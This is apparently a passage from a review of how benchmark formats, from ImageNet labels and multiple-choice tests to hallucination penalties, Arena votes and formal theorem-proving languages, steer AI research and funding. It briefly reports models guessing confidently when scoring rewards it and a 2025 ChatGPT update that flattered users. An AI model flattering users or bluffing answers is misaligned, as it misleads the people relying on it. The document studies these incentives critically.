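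The old labels had therefore favoured systems trained on labels made in the same way, much as BLEU favoured translation systems trained on the same parliamentary record as its references. The effect is smaller here, because the trained classifiers still lead. The new scoring is also more lenient because it accepts any valid label, so not all of the rise in scores comes from corrected mistakes.

*Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes a proof that when annotators are unreliable, one noisy label per item is the best choice for ranking models. That helps if the errors are random, but the habit of labelling a cluttered desk "desktop computer" is systematic, and a model can learn it.

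### Boxes and masks

COCO, a 2014 dataset, is built for cluttered pictures. According to Russakovsky and colleagues, it has more than 328,000 images, in which people outlined 2.5 million objects from 91 categories. A system has to find every object in those categories, name it, and mark its position with either a box or a mask that shows exactly which pixels belong to it.

Grading requires a rule for how closely a predicted box must match the true one. The usual measure is the area where the two boxes overlap, divided by the total area they cover. If an object fills a 10-by-10-pixel square and the predicted box is a 20-by-20-pixel square around it, the overlap is 100 pixels out of 400, or 0.25. The prediction fails PASCAL VOC's threshold of 0.5, although it contains the whole object. COCO averages results over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which rewards tight boxes. Missed objects and false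 alarms both lower the score.

AlexNet's classifier could not handle such a test on its own, because it returns 1,000 scores for the whole picture and cannot report three dogs and a bicycle. Requiring a different kind of answer can also deter entrants. When ImageNet's organisers first asked for a box around one object, in 2011, only two teams took part. The winning team, from Amsterdam, proposed regions that might contain an object and then classified each one. Mask R-CNN, a detector that Facebook researchers introduced in 2017 and tested on COCO, takes a similar approach with a neural network, which proposes regions and then predicts a category, a box and a mask for each.

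COCO built on ImageNet more than it replaced it. Developers usually took a network already trained on ImageNet and adapted it to find objects. *Datasets* describes this sort of pre-training as the main way the contest data reached practical applications. An architecture that did well at assigning single labels could therefore spread to detection, which makes it hard to separate the two formats' effects on research.

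### The same format with different pictures

To test how much ImageNet's particular photographs mattered, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, built a dataset with the same format and scale (1,000 categories with 1,000 examples each) but with contents as different as they could make them. They excluded ImageNet's categories, including its many dog breeds. A program chose pictures from a huge web collection by comparing their captions with dictionary definitions, and nobody checked the labels.

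Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine neural network architectures, from AlexNet to designs of the early 2020s, from scratch on the new data, with equal tuning budgets. The best reached only about 60% accuracy, against 85% on ImageNet, because the labels were so noisy. But the nine ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, and their improvements over AlexNet matched closely across the two datasets (correlation 0.99, slope 1.01).

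This is strong evidence against the idea that dog breeds or careful labelling determined which of these networks looked best. The experiment doesn't test the influence of the format, because both datasets have the same one. A test of the format would use the same pictures for a different task, such as drawing a box around every object or learning a category from five examples. The nine architectures are also all neural networks that became popular partly by doing well on ImageNet, so their order is no evidence about whether Fisher vectors would have lost on ImageNot too, or about designs that researchers abandoned. The experiment shows that these improvements would have raised scores on ImageNot once someone had made them, but not that researchers working on ImageNot would have made them.

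Content may matter more for images from outside the web. *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* reports tests of models pretrained on ImageNet on six practical collections, including satellite images and wildlife camera pictures. The models' ImageNet accuracy ranged from 57% to 83%, but on several of the collections, higher ImageNet accuracy did not consistently bring better results.

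Freiesleben and Zezulka separate what ImageNet scores can show about model rankings from what they can show about error rates. When researchers collected a new test set by following ImageNet's procedure, accuracy fell by 11% to 14%, but the models' ranking held. Rankings also tend to carry over to other image-classification benchmarks. Russakovsky and colleagues had also found that contest entries ranked in the same order under top-5 error, top-1 error (one guess only) and a score that penalizes near misses less. A better ImageNet score is therefore reasonable evidence that one classifier is better than another.

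The error rates are much less reliable. Freiesleben and Zezulka imagine a photograph labelled "miniature schnauzer". The guesses "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" earn full marks. A program that guesses two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign fails, though all five would be plausible for a dog sitting on a street. In 2015, an investor could have read that a network's error had dropped to 3.57%, below a trained person's roughly 5%. Those scores could justify backing that network over the previous year's if the investor needed to classify whole photographs, but not concluding that machines now recognised images better than people.

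### Category names as text

In 2021 OpenAI introduced CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions. It represents both as lists of numbers and classifies a photograph by finding the category name whose numbers match best. Users can supply new categories as text, without retraining the model or labelling more pictures. Models of this kind don't need ImageNet's training set, but they do need far more pictures, with captions. *LOVM* (2023) shows that the ranking of these models changes from one dataset to another, so ImageNet is also a poor guide to choosing between them.

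Multimodal language models answer in free text. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) fitted three of them to the one-label format by prompting them to act as an ImageNet classifier, choose one of 1,000 names, guess if unsure and never apologise.

The choice of format can reverse a comparison. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, tested several models on the same 31,250 ImageNet pictures in different ways. In one version the model named the object freely, and a program matched its answer to the nearest category. In another, the prompt listed all 1,000 names and the answer had to match one exactly. Scored against the original labels, the results were:

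| Model | Free answer | List of 1,000 names |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 62.0% | 43.4% |
| InternVL3.5 | 59.2% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3-VL | 68.7% | 63.9% |
| GPT-4o | 70.9% | 75.4% |

LLaVA-OneVision beats InternVL3.5 by almost three points when models answer freely, but loses by more than twenty when they must choose from a list. Part of the difference arises because models sometimes name something that is not on the list. Matching those answers to the nearest listed name raised LLaVA-OneVision's score to 52.7%, still well behind InternVL3.5. The pictures and labels did not change, so the comparison isolates the effect of the format, which ImageNot could not do. The models are no longer the newest, and there is no evidence here that a funder acted on either ranking.

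According to Volkov and colleagues, top-1 accuracy on ImageNet is still the most commonly reported score in visual recognition in 2026. Developers of multimodal models mostly report scores on multiple-choice questions that test reasoning about a picture instead. Kisel and colleagues also tried a multiple-choice format on ImageNet, with four options per picture, and it produced higher scores than the other versions. Accuracy fell by 10% to 15% when they replaced random wrong options with categories that a classifier tends to confuse with the right answer.

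## Language understanding: text spans, multiple choice and free answers

ImageNet's organisers could list every permitted answer in advance. Questions about text are harder to grade because a correct answer can be worded in many ways. For years, designers of language benchmarks avoided this problem by limiting systems to copying words from a passage, choosing a class label, or picking one of four letters. Many designers now let models write freely and have another model or a human voter grade the result.

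### Copying the answer from a passage

In SQuAD, which Rajpurkar and colleagues at Stanford introduced in 2016, a system receives a Wikipedia paragraph and a question about it, and has to answer by copying words from the paragraph. Paid online workers wrote more than 100,000 questions. One paragraph explains that precipitation "falls under gravity", and the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity".

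SQuAD has two scores. Exact match gives credit only for the same words as a human answer, while F1 gives partial credit:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the system's words that appear in the human answer, and recall is the share of the human answer's words that the system returned. A system that copies "under gravity" has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.67, but its exact match is zero.

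A 150-word paragraph contains 11,325 possible spans. The neural networks that did well on SQuAD gave each word two scores, one as a possible start of the answer and one as a possible end, for 300 scores in all. They then picked the best pair in which the end did not come before the start. Such a network can only return text from the paragraph, which is all SQuAD requires. SQuAD gives no credit for explaining an answer or asking what the user meant.

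In 2018 the Stanford group added more than 50,000 questions that the paragraph does not answer. The correct response to these is to return nothing. A strong system that had an F1 of 86% on the original questions scored 66% on the new version.

### A label for each pair of sentences

GLUE, a collection of nine tasks from 2018, requires even simpler output. In eight tasks, a system assigns a label to a sentence or a pair of sentences, for example whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In the ninth, it rates how similar two sentences are. GLUE also converts SQuAD to the labeling format by pairing each question with single sentences from its paragraph, so the system only has to decide whether a sentence contains the answer.

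Google's BERT, also from 2018, learned by predicting hidden words in a large body of text, using the words on both sides. To enter a benchmark, a team added a small output layer and trained the network a little further on that benchmark's examples, which is called fine-tuning. The layer returned one score per label for GLUE, and the start and end scores for SQuAD. BERT averaged 80.5 on GLUE, compared with 72.8 for OpenAI's first GPT model, which read only from left to right.

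A model that reads from left to right can write, because it never needs words that do not exist yet, but it is at a disadvantage when labelling a finished text. Google's team compared two versions of BERT trained on the same data, and the left-to-right version had an F1 of 77.8 on SQuAD against 87.9 for the other. GPT's ability to write did not raise its score on either benchmark. This is unusually clear evidence that the format favoured one design, and the other design later led to ChatGPT. OpenAI continued with that design and released GPT-2 in 2019, so the leaderboard evidently did not decide the company's spending.

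By 2019, systems had passed the estimated human score on GLUE, and its designers released SuperGLUE, with eight harder tasks. They considered only tasks with an automatic score that agreed well with human judgement, and noted that some text-generation tasks failed this condition because of problems with metrics such as BLEU. SuperGLUE did not include dialogue or long writing because they lacked a reliable automatic score.

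T5, another Google model from 2019, needed no separate output layers because it treated every task as text in and text out. Given "translate English to German: That is good.", the model wrote "Das ist gut." Given a sentence marked as a grammar question, it wrote "acceptable" or "not acceptable", and it also wrote similarity ratings as text, such as "3.8". On tasks with a fixed set of labels, the researchers counted any other output as wrong, though they never saw this happen. The largest version, with 11 billion parameters, scored 88.9 on SuperGLUE, just short of the human estimate of 89.8. A model that generated text could now compete with classifiers on SuperGLUE, but the benchmark still gave points only for labels and short answers.

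### Four letters

MMLU, from 2020, contains about 16,000 exam-style questions in 57 subjects, each with four options. It supplies only five example questions per subject for a model to learn from, whereas GLUE's largest tasks came with hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. A model must therefore have learned the subjects in earlier training, so the main barrier to entry shifted from labelled data to computing power.

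A language model can take the test without writing a sentence. The tester puts the examples, the question and the options into a prompt that ends with "Answer:", then counts whichever of A, B, C and D the model rates most probable as the next piece of text as its answer. GPT-3 scored 43.9% this way, against 25% for chance. But the format did not at first favour the largest generative model. UnifiedQA, a version of T5 that researchers had fine-tuned on other question sets, got the best score in the original paper, 48.9%, with about a sixteenth of GPT-3's parameters.

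The way testers read a model's answer can also change the ranking. In 2023 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and ran a public leaderboard, compared two kinds of scoring software on the same models, questions and options. One used the probabilities of the four letters, and the other used the probability of each full answer. Meta's largest LLaMA model scored about 64% by letters and 49% by full answers. Falcon-40B, a model from Abu Dhabi, scored about 56% by letters and 53% by full answers, so it ranked ahead of LLaMA only when scored by full answers.

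### The same questions without the options

Frederick Kelly introduced multiple choice in 1916 as a quick alternative to grading essays. Chandak and colleagues note that he later warned against tests that reduce learning to finding shortcuts.

They measured such shortcuts with the small model that was given only the options. It did well on MMLU-Pro and also scored 39% on MMLU. It scored 83% on a two-option version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and 51% on MMMU-Pro, whose questions are about pictures, with ten options and no picture. Other researchers had built GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up part of an older benchmark, to reduce this problem, but the model scored 93% on it, against 87% on the original. MMLU-Pro has more options than MMLU, which should make guessing harder, but GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra ones, and the model could apparently often distinguish them from the right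 answer.

These figures measure how much of a benchmark a system could answer without seeing the question. A model that sees the question may not use the shortcut. Without the special training, the same small model got only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone.

A second experiment compares graders directly. It uses the hardest problems from MATH, a set of competition questions that exists in free-answer and multiple-choice versions. A rule-based program can check whether a free answer is mathematically correct. Chandak and colleagues took its verdicts as the truth and measured how well other ways of grading one model, Qwen2.5-7B, agreed with them problem by problem. Their measure, Scott's π, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance:

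| Method of grading | Agreement (π) |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice with all options visible | 0.26 |
| Model judges each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| Model sees no options; the most probable one counts | 0.07 |
| Free answer; DeepSeek-V3 judges it without a reference | 0.72 |
| Free answer; a 1.7-billion-parameter model matches it to a reference | 0.97 |
| Free answer; DeepSeek-V3 matches it to a reference | 0.98 |

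In 85% of the cases where multiple-choice scoring was wrong, it gave the model credit for a problem the model could not solve unaided. A tiny model given the right answer also graded answers better than a model about 400 times larger that was not given it.

Free answers can also change how much room for progress a benchmark appears to have. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, scores fell by more than 20 points without the options, and the best model reached 60%. That result covers only the 126 questions that both annotators considered specific enough and limited to a single correct answer. Still, a funder who saw the multiple-choice scores in 2025 might have thought the benchmark was nearly exhausted. Matching does not suit translations or proofs, and Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could fool the matcher with vague answers.

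A defender of multiple choice could argue that recognising a good answer is a skill in itself, so the format shouldn't be judged by whether its results agree with those from free answers. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, accept that this skill is useful, for example when a model has to rank search results, but object to how much testing uses multiple choice. By their count, the format accounts for 32% of the tasks in the HELM test suite, 71% in OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 79% on Hugging Face's leaderboard. They estimate that only about 7% of requests in a sample of ChatGPT conversations ask the model to evaluate or compare something. Task counts are a crude measure of influence, but all three shares are far above 7%.

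Multiple-choice tests also require a single correct answer to questions that are matters of opinion. Balepur and colleagues cite a study in which people rated a supposedly wrong option as the most plausible in over 20% of commonsense questions. They think companies helped spread the format by advertising their multiple-choice scores, which gave researchers a reason to write more such tests. If so, the format steered the people who build benchmarks, though the paper has no figures for this.

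### When guessing pays

A blind guess is less likely to succeed when a question has no answer options, but under ordinary marking a wrong answer still loses no points. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this marking helps explain why models state falsehoods so confidently. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. A random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so on most benchmarks it would score about 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" scores zero.

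Suppose instead that a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. A model that is right with probability p can expect this many points from answering:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by 1 − t, which is positive, gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, or p − t. Answering therefore beats abstaining exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0 there is no penalty, so any chance of being right makes answering worthwhile.

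With t = 0.75, the penalty for a mistake is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. The paper prints 2, which is the penalty for a threshold of two thirds. A model that is 80% sure has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, and the model should abstain. The birthday guess would lose almost 3 points on average.

American college-entrance exams once penalized wrong answers, but few AI benchmarks do. Of ten that Kalai and colleagues checked, nine mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades answers from 1 to 10, and "I don't know" may score lower than a passable answer that contains falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues doubt that separate tests for invented facts can outweigh these incentives, and propose that the main benchmarks state a confidence threshold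 in their instructions.

The algebra shows what a model should do to maximise its score. Measuring how much of the guessing comes from benchmarks would require an experiment that trains the same model under two marking schemes. Kalai and colleagues trace some errors to pretraining, when a model learns to imitate its training text. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear only once, they expect the pretrained model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

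### A test with a penalty

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, penalizes wrong answers to 6,000 factual questions from fields such as law, health and software. The models have no search tools and are prompted to answer only if they are confident. A wrong answer loses as much as a correct answer earns, so t is 0.5. The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is wrong answers as a share of all questions the model did not get right.

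At the test's launch, GPT-5 and Grok 4 were the most accurate models, at 39%, but had hallucination rates of 81% and 64%. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, 4.8 out of 100, with an accuracy of 36%. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, which is what a program would score by always answering "I don't know".

By late 2026 the leading models had far more knowledge but still differed widely in how often they guessed. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives guessing rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

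The size of the penalty determines which of these models looks best. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a running leaderboard, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 comes first with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The other columns of this table follow by arithmetic from the published figures, per 100 questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Net score, penalty 1 | Net score, penalty 3 | Net score, penalty 9 |
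|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 67 | 43 | −29 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65.3 | 17.3 | 48 | 13 | −90 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 4.6 | 54 | 44 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2.1 | 46 | 42 | 29 |

Rounding could shift the last column by up to about ten points, but that would not change the order. Fable guesses on more than half of the questions it can't answer correctly, but it leads at a penalty of 1 because there are so few such questions. At a penalty of 3, it is roughly level with both Gemini models. At a penalty of 9, Argon scores highest, though it answers the fewest questions correctly of the four models. Models might well guess less if the prompt stated the heavier penalty, so the last two columns illustrate only the scoring rule.

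Google's models have changed the most. Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88% on the original version of the test in late 2025, less than a year before Argon's 4%. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes Argon's gains on the firm's general Intelligence Index partly to fewer hallucinations. The October version of the index gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucination (Artificial Analysis, 2026). If the index uses the plain rates, Argon gains about 2.3 points over Opus by guessing less and loses 1.7 points by knowing less.

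The timing is consistent with benchmarks steering research, but Google also has a reason to reduce invented facts whatever the benchmarks reward, because customers dislike them. OpenAI's hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra in September, then rose to 59% with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later (Artificial Analysis, 2026). *Why Language Models Hallucinate* has four authors, three of whom worked at OpenAI.

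### Judges and votes

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond as legacy evaluations, and most of the firm's index consists of coding, office work and scientific tasks. Some of these are graded against long lists of requirements instead of a reference answer. In GDP.pdf, which tests work with professional documents, experts wrote 1,275 criteria for responses about 100 files, and a response passes only if it meets every criterion that applies to it. GPT-6 Astra passed on 33.2% of tasks, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) still covers MMLU, a multiple-choice test, under language understanding, and uses the Arena leaderboard for text generation.

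On Arena, which researchers at Berkeley started in 2023, a visitor types any request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. This finally gives credit for the conversation and long writing that SuperGLUE left out. The votes produce ratings similar to those of chess players, in which a lead of d points corresponds to an expected share of wins of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In AA-3D, people compare interactive 3D scenes made by AI models. Artificial Analysis rates GPT-6.2 Astra at 1318 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 1271. On the usual scale, this 47-point lead means people should prefer Astra's scene about 57% of the time. An investor can see from the ratings which model is ahead, but not whether either model's scenes are any good.

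A model can also act as the judge, which is cheaper. In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues, who helped to start Arena, tested model judges for a bias towards length. They took answers that contained a list, added a reworded copy of the list, and had models compare the padded answer with the original. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded answer 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. But when the researchers swapped the order of two answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict only 65% of the time. A reference answer seems to help, since Chandak and colleagues saw no sign that their matchers favoured their own output.

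People vote for agreeable answers as well as correct ones. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users, and attributed the problem partly to training on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some newer tests are designed to separate style from substance. AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, rates analysis and presentation separately. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra was about 90 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol overall, although its presentation was worse. In a legal test listed by Artificial Analysis, a document that meets every criterion still gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination, a rule that penalises guessing in judged work.

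### Prizes, investments and a model made for voters

SQuAD brought its winners publicity, but there is no record of it leading to a grant or investment. In January 2018 Alibaba and Microsoft both announced systems with exact-match scores of 82.44 and 82.65, slightly above the human score of 82.30. For GLUE, the closest thing to documented spending is Google's decision in 2019 to use BERT in its search engine, for about one in ten English-language searches in the United States. A search engine has to determine whether a passage answers a question, which is almost exactly what GLUE's version of SQuAD tests. BERT's usefulness for search explains Google's investment at least as well as BERT's leaderboard position does.

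The clearest payments for fixed-answer tests went to people who write questions. In 2024 the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI offered $500,000 in prizes for contributions to Humanity's Last Exam. They wanted questions that were multiple-choice or had a short answer that software could check, so an expert whose best question needed an essay could not compete for the money. Preference voting attracted much more money. In May 2025 investors put $100 million into the company that runs Arena, at a valuation of $600 million. These payments went to the makers of tests, so they are weak evidence of which AI methods investors preferred.

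Meta's behaviour is better evidence that a format influenced a developer. In April 2025 it entered a conversation-tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on Arena, where it ranked second. The version Meta released to the public ranked 32nd. Singh and colleagues (2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Arena before the launch. Meta spent money on training a model that suited Arena's voters, though it has not published how much.

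## Theorem proving: which formal language the problems are written in

Software checks every proof in a benchmark of formal theorems, so these benchmarks need no voters or model judges. But their designers must choose which formal language to write the problems in. Several languages can express the same theorem, but a prover built for one usually can't read another, and a proof that takes one line in one language may take hundreds of steps in another.

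### Kernels and tactics

In a proof assistant, a user writes definitions, a theorem and a proof in the system's own language, and a core program called the kernel checks the proof against fixed logical rules. Widely used systems include Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq). *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI for formal mathematics, stresses that a proof the kernel accepts establishes only the exact statement that was entered. If someone mistranslates a problem into a different statement that happens to be true, the kernel will accept a proof of that statement.

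Users rarely write out every logical step. Instead, they call tactics, small programs that finish the current goal or break it into simpler goals. An induction tactic, for example, turns a claim about all natural numbers into a claim about zero and a claim about the step from n to n + 1. A faulty tactic can't make a false theorem pass, because the kernel still checks whatever proof the tactic builds.

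Metamath, an older and much simpler system, has no tactics. All its proofs rest on one rule, substitution, and even adding two long numbers can be tedious.

### The same prover in Metamath and Lean

miniF2F, the 2021 benchmark that includes the inequality ab ≤ 1, takes its name from the "formal-to-formal" rules of the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposal to build an AI that could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Half of its 488 problems form the test set. Of those 244, 20 come from the Olympiad, 60 from two American contests, and 130 from MATH, the collection that Chandak and colleagues later used to compare graders. The other 34 are further exercises in algebra, number theory and induction. Zheng and colleagues stated the problems in Lean and Metamath, and had partial versions for Isabelle and HOL Light.

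They then tested GPT-f, a language model with 700 million parameters that proposes proof steps while a search program tries them out. Two copies first trained on the same mathematical text from the web. One then trained on Metamath's library of proofs and the other on Mathlib, Lean's library. In each attempt at a problem, the search could extend up to 128 unfinished proofs, with 16 proposed steps for each. The table also includes the paper's simple searcher, whose fixed list of steps consists of Lean tactics:

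| Prover | Language | Solved in one attempt | Solved within eight attempts | Average steps per proof found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-f | Metamath | 1.3% | 1.6% | 20.3 |
| GPT-f | Lean | 24.6% | 29.2% | 2.5 |
| Simple searcher | Lean | 18.0% | – | 1.8 |

Within eight attempts, GPT-f solved about 4 of the 244 problems in Metamath and about 71 in Lean. The searcher also did far better in Lean than the trained GPT-f model did in Metamath. Even when the searcher could only try each tactic once on the original statement, it proved 23 problems, nearly a tenth of the test, each with a single tactic.

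The inequality shows how much work a tactic can do. GPT-f's Lean proof is the single line already described, a call to the tactic `nlinarith`. The tactic assumes the opposite of the goal and looks for a contradiction. After multiplying out (a − b)², it can treat a², b² and ab as three separate unknowns, x, y and z:

- x + y = 2, which the problem states
- x − 2z + y ≥ 0, because (a − b)² is not negative
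- z > 1, the opposite of the goal

Substituting the first line into the second gives 2 − 2z ≥ 0, so z is at most 1, which contradicts the third line. No unknown is squared or multiplied by another, so a standard routine for linear inequalities can find the contradiction. In Metamath, a prover has to justify each rearrangement with theorems from the library, and GPT-f never found a proof.

The simple searcher could use `nlinarith` but could not give it (a − b)², because that expression doesn't appear in the problem. Zheng and colleagues take this as a reason to use generative models with Lean, since such models can write a useful fact that isn't already in the statement. So besides raising scores on this problem, Lean favored combining a language model that supplies the idea with a tactic that does the algebra.

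Some of the gap between the two copies of GPT-f may come from differences in their training. They learned from different libraries, and the Lean copy also used an extra training technique that draws on low-level records of existing proofs. But the simple searcher scored 18% with no training, which suggests that the tactics explain most of the gap. Running GPT-f in Lean without the powerful tactics would show whether they do.

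A larger omission is Isabelle, which also has powerful tactics. The researchers did not run GPT-f on it, so the experiment gives good reason to choose Lean over Metamath but little evidence of how Lean compares with its closer rivals.

### Problems that did not fit

To compare formal languages, the miniF2F team needed problems that most of the languages could express. The benchmark therefore includes little geometry or combinatorics, which the systems' libraries covered poorly at the time. The team also dropped word problems when most of the difficulty was in turning the story into mathematics.

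For multiple-choice questions, they usually stated only the correct option. In one contest question from 2000, two non-zero numbers satisfy ab = a − b, and contestants must choose which of five values a/b + b/a − ab could take. In the formal version, the task is to prove that the value is 2. Over a common denominator, the expression is (a² + b² − (ab)²)/ab. Since ab = a − b, the numerator equals a² + b² − (a − b)², or 2ab, and dividing by ab leaves 2. A contestant would need the same algebra, so giving away the answer doesn't make this problem much easier. Giving it away can matter far more in problems like "find the smallest C", or in the fair number of Olympiad problems that require finding all the numbers with some property.

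The supplied answers also make it hard to compare formal and ordinary tests. Zheng and colleagues report that GPT-3 solved 6.0% of MATH's algebra problems in English, while GPT-f solved 51.4% of the algebra problems they had formalised from MATH and the simple searcher solved 31.4%. They offer this comparison as a rough measure of what a formal system adds. But GPT-3 had to find each answer itself, and the formal set left out the problems that were hardest to translate.

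MiniF2F warned that its mix of problems could skew research, and a division of labour at the 2024 Olympiad fits that warning. According to Jiang and colleagues, AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry in its own symbolic language, while AlphaProof worked on the other problems in Lean. But Lean's thin coverage of geometry would have been a reason for that split even without miniF2F, so the split is weak evidence that the benchmark steered anyone.

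Libraries still limit which problems benchmark designers can set. The Lean project's own leaderboard for AI formalisation is meant for hard problems that people can state mostly with Mathlib's existing definitions, plus perhaps a page of extra setup. Its organiser also tends to drop any problem that Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, can solve with a single query, and acknowledges that this puts Aristotle at a disadvantage.

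### When TPTP added a higher-order language

An earlier change of language had more time to affect research. A statement in first-order logic can cover all the individuals in a domain, such as all numbers, but it can't directly cover all functions or all sets of them. Higher-order logic allows such statements, which is why many proof assistants use it, but it is harder to automate.

TPTP, short for Thousands of Problems for Theorem Provers, is a library of test problems for programs that search for proofs without human help. It began in the early 1990s and at first contained only first-order problems. An annual contest, CASC, uses problems from the library and counts how many each prover solves within a time limit. Higher-order provers had no equivalent, so the European Union paid for a project to build one. The project's stated objective on CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects,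 was to supply the commonly accepted infrastructure that the field lacked.

Sutcliffe and Benzmüller report in *Automated Reasoning in Higher-Order Logic using the TPTP THF Infrastructure* that TPTP added a higher-order language called THF and, in 2009, its first 2,729 THF problems. Four provers entered CASC's new higher-order division that year. According to Benzmüller (2014), in *Higher-Order Automated Theorem Provers*, the 2010 winner solved 56% more problems than the previous winner, and the next three winners improved by 21%, 35% and 21%. Compounded, these gains amount to roughly a threefold improvement in four years.

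Some problems are easier in the new language, THF. One example is the rule that A ∪ (B ∩ C) equals (A ∪ B) ∩ (A ∪ C). In THF, a set is a function that returns "true" for its members, so x belongs to A ∪ B when A(x) or B(x) is true. Once a prover has replaced the set symbols with their definitions, it only has to show that "A(x) or (B(x) and C(x))" is equivalent to "(A(x) or B(x)) and (A(x) or C(x))", which it can do with an eight-row truth table. In the usual first-order version, sets are individuals like any others, and the prover has to find and combine the right axioms about membership.

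Sutcliffe and Benzmüller compared results on 78 set-theory problems that existed in both a first-order and a higher-order language. Four higher-order provers solved between 76 and 78 of them, and four leading first-order provers solved between 69 and 76. The higher-order prover Satallax averaged 0.01 seconds per solved problem, against 5.19 seconds for Vampire, a first-order prover. But an automatic version of Isabelle, also a higher-order prover, averaged 7.12 seconds, longer than three of the first-order provers. Because the provers differed as well as the language, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed to the difference in results.

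CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* credits the project with contributing to five automatic higher-order provers and strongly influencing three grant proposals. This is an unusually direct link between a format and funding, but the claim comes from the project's own report, which does not record whether the proposals succeeded.

A later grant from the European Research Council had another motive. It funded Matryoshka, a five-year project to strengthen higher-order automation. Blanchette, Fontaine and colleagues explain in *Stronger Higher-Order Automation* that users of proof assistants often complained that the software did too little for them. Existing tools translated users' goals into first-order logic and sent them to first-order provers, but the translation hid structure that the provers could have used. Matryoshka's researchers extended the prover Zipperposition, which finished 20 percentage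 points ahead of its closest rival at CASC in 2020, according to *Superposition with Lambdas* (2021). THF gave the researchers a place to show this result, but proof assistant users would have wanted better automation anyway.

New problems can also change provers without a new language. *Theorem Proving in Large Formal Mathematics as an Emerging AI Field* (2012) reports that prover developers responded when TPTP and CASC added problems from the library of Mizar, another proof assistant. Those problems were in the existing first-order language. Since THF was introduced with thousands of new problems, some of its effect probably came from the problems rather than the language.

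The specialist provers did not keep their lead. Suttner, Sutcliffe and Perrault, in *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), describe a burst of progress on one typed first-order language in 2014 and 2015, when Vampire became able to read it. Scores rose because a strong prover could now enter, though an outsider might have mistaken the rise for a breakthrough in reasoning. Vampire later gained support for higher-order logic too. In 2025 it won all eight divisions of CASC, according to CIIRC CTU's *The Vampire theorem prover dominates all eight categories at the world championship* (2025). *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4* (2026) gives its score in the higher-order division as 449 out of 500. FORSYTE's *Vampire & VaLeaDate successfully participated in the CASC competition at FLoC2026* (2026) reports that it won every theorem-proving category again in 2026.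 A new language can therefore exclude an established method for years, but the method may still recover once it supports that language.

### Grants for Lean

The best count of grants by language comes from the AI for Math Fund, which the nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy runs with money from the trading firm XTX Markets. *AI for Math Fund announcement* (Constantin, 2024) invited projects on "AI methods for proof assistants or other formal verification tools", and the call for proposals did not require Lean. The fund received 280 submissions, and UCLA Computer Science reports that XTX doubled its commitment from $9 million to $18 million because so many of them were good. In September 2025 the fund announced 29 grants of up to $1 million each.

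In *AI for Math fund projects*, a discussion on the Lean community's forum, Morrison (2025) counted 17 abstracts that mention Lean, or 59% of the grants. More projects probably use Lean, since one participant replied that it was a big part of a project whose abstract didn't mention it. Another wrote that the fund seemed to have edited their text before publishing it, so the abstracts may not exactly match what applicants proposed.

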